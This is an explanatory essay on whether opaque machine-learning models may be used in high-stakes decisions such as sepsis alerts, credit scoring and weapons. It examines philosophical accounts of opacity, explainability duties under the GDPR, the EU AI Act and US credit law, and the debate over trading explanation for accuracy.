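# The use of opaque AI in high-stakes decisions when explainability requirements are unmet

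## Opaque models, explanations and the human in the loop

Machine-learning systems now inform decisions about medical treatment, credit, hiring, public benefits and military targets. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the system's outputs fit a body of past cases, so programmers do not write out the rules it follows. Many of the most accurate systems are opaque, meaning that their users, and often their makers, cannot follow or survey the path from input to output. Ethical principles and some laws call for explanations that these systems cannot supply, and people who study the problem disagree about when, if ever, it is acceptable to use them where mistakes can cause serious harm.

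Hospital sepsis alerts are a useful example. Sepsis is an abnormal response to infection that can lead to organ failure and death, and early treatment saves lives. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues built an alert called Sepsis Watch for the emergency department of Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, and describe it in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019). Every hour, a deep neural network calculates a new risk score from each adult patient's record. If the score passes 60%, the patient's card turns red on a tablet that a nurse monitors. The nurse phones the attending physician with the risk category, and the physician decides whether to treat. The physician does not see the screen, and nobody can tell her why the score is high. About one in five flags at this threshold was correct.

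Suppose she examines a flagged patient and finds little besides a slightly fast pulse. If the patient has sepsis, waiting could be fatal. But four out of five flagged patients do not have sepsis, and for them antibiotics and further tests have downsides. When may she act on a score that nobody can explain, and when may a hospital organize her work around one?

The possible gains are large. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER, another neural network for sepsis, at two emergency departments in San Diego. After the alert was introduced, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that the team's statistical model projected without it. The study had no comparison group from the same months, and only one of the two hospitals showed a significant drop. A systematic review, *Artificial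 Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found only non-randomised evidence on how alerts of this kind affect deaths. The benefit is therefore unproven, but a hospital that rules out opaque models on principle may be missing a chance to prevent deaths.

### Why a trained network is opaque

Anyone who has a neural network's file can inspect every calculation in it. The inputs are numbers, such as temperature, age and the level of lactate in the blood. A unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function:

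h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on until a final unit produces the risk score. The Duke network is recurrent, meaning it also carries values forward in time, so the score at 3 p.m. depends on the morning's readings too. A person with a calculator could check any one of these steps.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives two reasons why checking a network's steps tells a physician little. There are too many steps to survey, and they are sub-symbolic, meaning that a value of 0.37 in a middle layer need not stand for "blood pressure is falling" or anything else a physician has a word for. A physician can therefore know in general terms what the network does without knowing why it scored one patient higher than another. The network's overall behaviour is similarly opaque,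 which makes its errors hard to foresee. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which classified a full moon as an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway.

The usual philosophical definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. Humphreys was writing about simulations, but the definition is now applied more widely.

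Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that this definition of opacity is unclear about what counts as an element. If a computation is divided into a few big steps, a scientist can know them all and nothing is opaque, but if it is divided into single additions, it becomes doubtful that each one is relevant. The philosophers Durán and Formanek had tried to repair the definition by asking whether a person can survey every step of the justification, which Beisbart reads as checking it by hand. Beisbart agrees that most simulations fail that test but thinks it captures only part of the problem. Beisbart instead defines a method as opaque to the degree that humans have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise.

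That account suits the sepsis alert better. If an assistant rechecked every multiplication behind one alert and found no error, the physician would know that the score follows from the weights and the patient's record. She still would not know what about this patient pushed the score up, or whether it makes medical sense. The account also makes opacity a matter of degree, a view San Pedro defends in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*.

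### Secrecy, lack of training, and opacity in principle

People also call a system opaque when its owner will not disclose it, or when a user lacks the training to read it. In an influential 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell separated both from the opacity that comes with machine learning itself, a distinction that matters because the remedies differ.

A model can be opaque because its developer keeps it secret, even when it is simple enough to follow. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe it as a proprietary penalized logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the patient's data converted into a probability, with a penalty during training that keeps the weights small. Someone who had the weights could follow the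 calculation. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases in which the people affected cannot learn how a system reached its output although the institution behind it could find out. Publishing the model would remove this kind of opacity, but it would help less with Epic's second version, which adds up the results of many decision trees. Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

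A model can also be opaque to people because they lack training. A nurse who has never studied statistics may be unable to read a logistic regression, but a course or a helpful colleague can fix this. The Duke physician would be unable to follow a deep network even if it were published and the physician had taken a course.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that no human is in a position to understand, and hold that virtually all models trained on large datasets are both. Their case for opacity in practice is convincing, since the models have too many nodes and weights for people to follow and developers may retrain them faster than anyone can review them. Their case for opacity in principle is weaker. They point out that training sets part of the program,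 not necessarily under human oversight, and that people may not know afterwards which parts came from the designers and which from the data. This shows that nobody knows, which is weaker than showing that nobody could find out. Humphreys allowed that a simulation would no longer be opaque if mathematicians found an exact solution to its equations. By contrast, Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the limits of the person looking. Müller reserves the term "deep opacity" for cases that even an expert's best efforts could not clear up.

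It is not yet known how much of the opacity of today's models is permanent. But the physician has only minutes to decide, so the problem arises for her even if the model is opaque only in practice.

### Transparency, explainability and interpretable models

This field has no settled vocabulary. Zhong (2026) observes in *GFGE* that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability, while others use the words interchangeably. The definitions below follow common usage where it exists.

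Transparency is openness about a system, which may cover its purpose, data, performance, limits or inner workings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats transparency as a property of the whole system and its governance. Explainability is the narrower ability to give a person an understandable account of why a system produced an output.

Clinicians who use Sepsis Watch get a lot of information about the model but almost none about why it flagged a particular patient. The Duke team gave them a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, in the style of a drug label, that covers the model's purpose, its test results and the settings where it should not be used, such as intensive care without further evaluation. The team also wrote that the model is not interpretable and provides no rationale for high risk scores. They had made no deliberate effort to explain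 the scores, partly because regulations promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause.

An interpretable model is simple enough in form for a person to follow its reasoning directly. This emphasis on form comes from *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), which ties interpretability to how a model is built rather than to its particular parameter values. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) likewise describes it as something designers usually build in so that people can reason about the model without extra tools. Epic's first sepsis model, the reverse of the Duke case, had an interpretable form but little transparency because it was proprietary.

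A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate step produces after the model has run. COMPOSER's alert includes one. When a nurse opens a high-risk patient's chart, the alert displays the model's "top reasons", the features that contributed most to the score. The Duke physician gets no such explanation. But the list doesn't make the network any simpler, and it doesn't show how the network combined the features. Whether such lists lead to better decisions has to be tested by experiment.

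COMPOSER also marks a case "indeterminate" and makes no prediction if the patient's data differ too much from the cases in its training set. This gives staff some indication of when to trust the model but does not explain any individual score.

### Who must act

A human is in the loop if a person must approve or make each decision. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Humans are out of the loop if the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. When people do nothing, the system still acts in the last two cases, but not in the first.

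At Duke, an alert leads to antibiotics only if the nurse calls and the physician orders treatment, so both are in the loop. If the software placed the order itself and gave the physician ten minutes to cancel, she would be on the loop. If she could not cancel, she would be out of the loop. The network and its error rate are the same in all three versions, but the consequences of an error are very different.

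Wood and Rebera make the same point with a security camera. If an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat, a guard can look at the footage, see no weapon and correct the mistake. If the same system is in a weapon that engages targets beyond the range of its operator's connection, there may be nobody who can halt the attack. They also warn that having a person in the loop does not ensure that the person can intervene as required, because people may misunderstand the system, be too slow (as in high-frequency trading) or defer to the machine.

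The sepsis alert also offers no safeguard when the model misses a case. The nurse calls only about patients the software has flagged, so a missed patient depends on ordinary clinical attention. That is no worse than before the alert was introduced, unless staff have come to take the absence of a call as a sign that a patient is well.

### Belief, use and reasons

Arguments about opaque systems often conflate three questions: whether the physician may believe the output, whether the hospital may use the system, and whether anyone owes the patient reasons.

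Buijsman distinguishes between justified belief in an AI system's output and justified use of the system. Belief is epistemically justified when someone has good enough grounds to think the output is correct. Reliabilists, for instance, hold that a process that usually yields true beliefs supplies such grounds. Use is practically justified when someone has good enough moral and prudential reasons to use the system or act on its output. Buijsman grants that justified use may require justified belief.

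In the sepsis case, whether to believe a flag and whether to use the system are separate questions. One flag in five is correct, so a flag alone doesn't give the physician good grounds to believe that the patient has sepsis. It may give her good grounds to believe, before she examines anyone, that the risk is around 20%, which is enough to justify a telephone call. So it can be right to use a system whose flags nobody should treat as diagnoses. An alert can also be a bad idea even when its scores are believable, because it interrupts people until they stop responding. Something similar had happened at Duke, where an earlier sepsis alert produced a pop-up more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications.

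The patient's claim is different again. Müller argues that when people ask "why?" about a decision, they want reasons that justify it as well as a causal account. A patient who asks why the hospital is giving her antibiotics would learn little from a complete printout of the network's weights. The physician could answer her by saying "Your lactate is high and your blood pressure is dropping." The physician can say this without understanding the network, but only if she had more to go on than the alert.

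### Sensitivity and specificity

Much of the dispute depends on how accurate a system is, and a single accuracy figure leaves out too much. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model was interpretable in form, but it performed poorly in an external test. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, counting an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours. On that measure there were 3,730 sepsis cases, of which the model flagged 550, a sensitivity of 14.7%. It raised no alert in 135,522 of the 142,155 other visits, a specificity of 95.3%, while a random alert simulated for comparison reached 95.5%.

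The chance that a flagged patient has sepsis is the positive predictive value, which depends on how common sepsis is as well as on sensitivity and specificity. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems, setting the threshold at each to give a sensitivity of 60%. At the University of Michigan, specificity was 83% at that threshold, and 4.1% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. Out of 1,000 such encounters, 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags about 25 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163. About 25 of the 188 flags are therefore correct, or 13%.

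Each hospital chooses its own threshold. A lower one catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Boussina and colleagues set theirs for a sensitivity of 80%, at which earlier work had reported a positive predictive value of 20.1%. The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. To reach 60% sensitivity with the second version of Epic's model, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, even though each site had tuned the model on its own patients. Sepsis Watch seems to have worked more consistently across sites. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a test of it on 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments of another health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* rates its performance across sites as strong but notes that such results remain uncommon.

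## What explainability and transparency rules require

In 2018 Luciano Floridi and colleagues published an ethical framework for AI4People, a European forum on the social effects of AI. They compared 47 principles from six earlier sets and found that the four standard principles of medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be just) covered much of their content. They added a fifth, explicability, which means being able to understand how an AI system works (intelligibility) and to identify who is responsible for the way it works (accountability).

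Floridi and colleagues argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand its effects. They cannot sensibly decide whether to delegate a decision to it unless they know how it would act in their place. Holding someone to account for a bad outcome also requires some understanding of why it happened.

These arguments require different kinds of knowledge. By testing a sepsis alert on past patients, a hospital can learn a good deal about its benefits, its harms and how it is likely to behave, without anyone understanding the network's inner workings. Only the argument from accountability concerns the cause of a particular outcome, and even there a hospital can accept responsibility for an error that nobody can trace. An opaque model therefore fails the principle if "how does it work?" refers to its inner workings,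 but it can still provide much of what Floridi and colleagues wanted the principle to achieve. Lawmakers have mostly regulated the parts separately, with different duties towards users, overseers and the people affected.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic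 involved" and about the likely consequences for them.

The word "solely" could make these rules easy to avoid. A lender could have an employee sign off on each refusal the software recommends, then claim that a human made the decision.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose after a bank refused a loan to an applicant, OQ. The bank had received OQ's score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. When OQ asked about the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

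Article 22 applies only to a decision about an individual that is solely automated and has serious enough effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was the type of decision Article 22 covers (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It was less clear whether a score counted as a decision.

The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The bank did so here. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the Court's observation that a low score leads the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The Court was also concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. As the law firm TLT explains, SCHUFA would then not have to give the applicant information about the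 logic behind the score, and the bank would not have that information to give.

The judgment means that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by putting a person between the score and the customer. What matters is how much the score determines that person's decision. The Court gave no percentage, which leaves a wide range of uncertain cases between a score that settles almost every decision and one that a loan officer weighs against other evidence. Article 22 clearly does not apply to a physician who examines every flagged patient and rejects most of the flags, but it may apply to one who orders antibiotics whenever the card turns red.

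An organisation that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore has a reason to give its staff real discretion, but also to exaggerate how much they have. A regulator would need records of how often staff depart from the score to tell the difference.

### What an explanation must contain

For some years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. A recital in the law's explanatory preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but Article 22 does not. The Court settled much of the dispute in February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

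An Austrian mobile phone operator turned down a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The customer's credit score was actually good, as the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, or at least by failing to justify why it could not. That decision was final, but the court that had to enforce it did not know what the company should disclose, so it asked the CJEU.

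The Court answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The explanation must also be transparent and easily accessible, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. These requirements are meant to let the customer understand the decision and challenge it.

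A lender can often work out how a change in an applicant's data would affect the score without understanding its model. Suppose the lender requires a score of at least 0.60 and its neural network gives an applicant 0.57. The lender changes the number of missed payments in the data from two to one and runs the network again. If the new score is 0.62, the lender can truthfully tell the applicant that one fewer missed payment would have changed the result. She can then check the number of missed payments and have it corrected if she missed only one.

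The answer is limited, though, because a different change, such as a longer time in the same job, might also have changed the result, and one missed payment might matter much less for another applicant. The Court offered this kind of information as an example, so a company that supplies it has not necessarily met the whole duty. It must still explain how it used the data. With a weighted sum, like the first version of Epic's sepsis model, a company could say in plain words which items counted for and against the person. With a deep network, it can describe the inputs, the outcome the model was trained to predict, the threshold and the effect of changing particular entries. That may well be enough, but under the judgment a court could still ask for more.

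The words "actually applied" also rule out explanations that are plausible but inaccurate. If a post hoc explanation names income as the main factor when the network relied mostly on the applicant's address, the explanation does not meet the requirement, however clear the applicant finds it. A company that uses post hoc explanations needs some way to show that they are faithful to the model.

A company also cannot refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. If it believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that generally deny access when it would reveal a trade secret. Review by an authority or court can deal with secrecy, but it cannot help if the company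 does not know why its model gave the score.

These GDPR provisions may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would relax Article 22. For example, it would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 1 July, reports that the package still had to go through the legislative process, and that governments had postponed a vote planned for 29 June because they disagreed about its content. A separate package with a similar name, which amends the AI Act, became law in mid-2026.

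### What the AI Act requires for users and overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems in areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it. In the sepsis case, a company that sells the alert would be the provider and the hospital the deployer.

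Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and the foreseeable risks. "When appropriate", they must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people. They must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

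Duke's one-page Model Facts sheet already contains much of this. A provider could write a full set of such instructions for a network whose workings nobody understands. Article 13 is about interpreting and using the output. The preamble's passage on opacity, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, could support a stricter reading, because it states that the design should enable deployers to understand how the system works. But courts use recitals to interpret EU laws and do not treat them as separate duties. The stricter reading would also make the words "where applicable" hard to explain, since every provider would have to supply the means of explanation.

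Human oversight is the subject of Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
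- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

The Duke physician could do most of this today. If she knows that about one flag in five is correct, she can interpret a flag properly, and she is free to disregard it. She does not need to know why the score is high. Monitoring for anomalies is harder. A hospital can notice over several months that the alert has become less accurate, but the physician may have no way to spot a single bad score unless she has independent evidence from the patient.

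Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. A person on the loop may be enough, depending on the risk. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

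Article 14 mainly regulates how the system is designed. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. The requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of over-reliance is weak if awareness does little to reduce it. Experiments can test whether it does.

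### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Articles 13 and 14 serve the people who use a system, while Article 86, in the European Commission's consolidated text, serves the people affected by its use. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

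Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act plainly covers decisions that a human makes with a machine's help. *Recital 171*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the AI system's output and states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. So a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after reading an AI ranking might have a claim under Article 86, even if the recruiter exercised enough judgement to keep the decision outside Article 22.

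The explanation required by Article 86 covers the decision and the system's part in it. If a recruiter rejects an applicant because she lacks a required licence, and the model's ranking only determined which applications he read first, he can explain both facts without knowing how the model works. Explaining the decision is harder if he rejects everyone ranked below 50, because the rank is then the main element of the decision, and telling the applicant that she was ranked 51st gives her nothing to challenge. He would need to find out which parts of her application lowered her rank. An opaque model is therefore easier to reconcile with Article 86 the more the human decision-maker contributes reasons of their own.

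The right is also subject to exceptions in EU or national law, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. For these reasons AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical effect may be small and that it remains secondary to the GDPR. The right does not cover Annex I products, so a patient could not invoke it for an ordinary medical device. Annex III does include emergency patient triage systems, but lawyers could dispute whether a sepsis alert in an emergency department is one.

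### Which duties the 2026 amendment delayed

Providers were due to comply with most of the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on whether standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

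The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14 (Section 2) and Article 26 (Section 3). Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX and is not delayed. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces the amended list of dates, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. The right has therefore formally applied since that date, and the amendments did not change its wording.

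But Article 86 may have little practical effect before December 2027, because lawmakers delayed Section 1, which contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A company could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet, so no decision triggers Article 86. A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could have changed its date when they changed so many others.

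The amended Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle for the applicant. It exempts operators, a term that includes deployers, from the Act for high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless the design later changes significantly. The exemption does not cover the Act's prohibitions, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption makes Article 86 inapplicable to nearly every Annex III system now in use. The applicant's best answer is that the preamble describes this grace period as time for providers to adapt their products, which is no reason to withhold explanations. But the wording favours the company. Until a court decides, someone denied credit by an algorithm has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

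### Credit refusals in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender must notify a rejected applicant, generally within 30 days, and either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so the American rule avoids the European dispute over what counts as a decision based "solely" on automated processing.

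The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to pick its reasons for a denial. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark, and to report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. If those applicants averaged 40 points for payment history and 25 for length of employment, and this applicant got 15 and 20, the lender would list payment history first. This takes only subtraction with a traditional scorecard, but a neural network does not award separate points for each factor. The lender then needs a post hoc method to divide up the score, and the reasons it reports are only as accurate as that method.

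A lender must give its real reasons, even if they don't make sense to the applicant. Under the commentary, for example, a lender must disclose the age of a car if it was a principal reason, even when its link to creditworthiness is unclear. An applicant can therefore receive a lawful notice and still not know why the factor should count against her.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by saying its algorithm is too complex to understand. The circular is guidance, which the agency can withdraw, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation. Of the rules described here, this duty comes closest to forbidding some opaque models outright. A lender may use a model that nobody understands only if it can still accurately identify what counted against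 each person it refuses.

### Human control in war

Military commitments are mostly about who decides, and they give the people affected no right to reasons. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every attack, but it does require an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI go further by calling for relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. But commanders are left to judge how much understanding is appropriate, and an operator could know a targeting system's purpose, tested limits and controls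 without being able to follow how its network produces a result.

International commitments are more limited. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, the White House wrote that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only nuclear weapons and does not specify how a human must exercise that control.

A president could keep the final decision and still base it on an opaque early-warning system. The commitment does not require anyone to understand why that system reported an attack.

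### Can an opaque model comply?

Most of these rules require information that somebody can use. A customer might use it to challenge a refusal, a hospital to interpret a score, or an operator to stop a machine. An opaque model can often supply this information, with the qualifications below.

| Duty | What the duty-holder must provide | Can an opaque model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability principle (ethical, not legal) | An answer to how the system works, and someone responsible for it | Only in part: people can take responsibility, but nobody can follow the workings |
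| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | For the person affected: which data counted and how, plus a way to contest the decision in most cases | Probably, if the company can show that its account is faithful to the model |
| AI Act Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | For deployers: instructions, accuracy, limits and risks | Yes |
| AI Act Article 14 (same dates) | For overseers: the means to monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | Mostly, though single errors may be hard to spot |
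| AI Act Article 86 (formally since August 2026) | For the person affected: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes if a human has independent reasons; doubtful if the score settles the matter |
| US credit notices | For the applicant: the specific principal reasons for refusal | Only if the lender can identify those reasons accurately |
| Military human control | Human judgement over the use of force, and human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, on the current wording |

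## The argument that accuracy matters more than explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should not give up accuracy in order to get explanations. London traces the demand for explanations to a picture of expertise that fits structural engineers. An engineer knows how loads and materials behave, can calculate what a bridge will bear, and can tell a client why a pillar has to stand where it does. Doctors seldom understand the body that well. The argument runs as follows:

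1. Doctors often treat patients successfully without knowing why the treatment works.
2. When doctors do have an explanation, it is often wrong, so careful testing is a better guide to what helps patients.
3. A less accurate tool harms patients, because it misses disease or leads to unnecessary tests.
4. The most accurate tools are often opaque, so a rule that favours explainable tools will often leave hospitals with less accurate ones.
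5. Therefore, where medicine lacks causal knowledge, hospitals and regulators should not put explainability ahead of accuracy.

Buijsman reads this argument as the view that a procedure is just if it gives the right result often enough. Criminal trials are the usual example.

London would have regulators clear even an accurate model only for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for a specific condition. Developers would test it on several datasets and then run trials comparing patient outcomes with those under current practice. Hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards.

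### Acting without knowing why

The argument's first premise, that doctors already rely on treatments and judgments they cannot fully explain, is true. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They also adjust treatments for patients who are older or sicker than the people in the trials, and cannot always explain how they decided what to change.

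The comparison with lithium supports the argument less than it seems to. A randomised trial of lithium shows what happens when doctors give people the drug, while a test of a model on old records shows only how well its scores match what happened to past patients. The equivalent of the lithium trial would compare care with the model to care without it. London asks for such trials, but few opaque systems have been through one. For sepsis alerts, the systematic review of clinical decision support found only non-randomised evidence on deaths, so the case for them is incomplete by London's standard.

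Evidence about a drug also generalizes better from one place to another than evidence about an AI model. A lithium tablet has the same contents in Michigan as in Atlanta, but the second version of Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds in the two places.

A psychiatrist who cannot say how lithium works can still tell a patient that she is prescribing it because the patient has bipolar disorder and lithium makes relapses less likely. But a physician who relies on an opaque diagnosis lacks a reason to think that this patient has the disease. London answers that clinicians' judgements about individual patients are often just as opaque, which is the charge of a double standard discussed below.

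### What exposed the error in the pneumonia model

London has good grounds for trusting tests over theories, because medicine has a long record of plausible explanations that turned out to be false. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the trial early because more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

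But a body of theory that is often wrong can still help people catch mistakes. The best-known example is a mid-1990s study of pneumonia, which Caruana (2017) describes in lecture slides. About 10% of the patients died. The researchers wanted to predict which patients were at low risk, so that doctors could send them home with antibiotics and admit the rest. Neural networks were the most accurate of the several kinds of model they compared, but the researchers decided that logistic regression was safer for patients.

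Their reason came from a different model in the comparison, which learned readable if-then rules from the data. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. People with asthma tended to seek help sooner, and doctors, who thought pneumonia put them in great danger, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

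A test of accuracy would have missed the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 100 have asthma. All 100 go to intensive care, and 5 of them die. Of the other 900, 95 die. A model trained on these records puts the risk of death at 5% for patients with asthma and about 11% for everyone else, and both figures match the next year's records. The hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home. Because the model rates asthmatic patients as low risk, they lose the intensive care that kept their death rate low. If 20% of them die without it, deaths in this group rise from 5 to 20.

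People caught the error because they could read one of the models and because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The error was not visible in the neural network, but the researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern from the same data.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later returned to pneumonia with a type of interpretable model called a generalized additive model. In its basic form it calculates the probability of death, p, from a sum:

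log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Training fits a separate curve for each input instead of the fixed weight used in logistic regression, so the risk can stay flat until age 60 and then climb steeply. A doctor can examine each curve on its own and delete or redraw one that makes no medical sense.

The conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that chest pain and heart disease also lowered the predicted risk in the additive model. The rule-based model had learned no rules about either, so nobody in the 1990s had noticed these patterns. The researchers now believe the old network had learned them too. If they had corrected it only for asthma and put it to use, the other two faults would have remained.

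London replies that the model correctly predicted who would die given the care patients normally received, but that using it to decide who needed that care would have been a mistake. London recommends defining the question and validating the model for that use. London adds that, with fuller treatment records, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

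London is right about the two questions, but the remedy would put patients at risk. If nearly all asthmatic patients went to intensive care, the records contain too few who did not for any model to learn how such patients would fare without it. Validating the model for the decision to send people home would require a trial in which some asthmatic patients went home on its recommendation. Reading the rule allowed researchers to find the problem before anyone was harmed, rather than after some patients in a trial had died.

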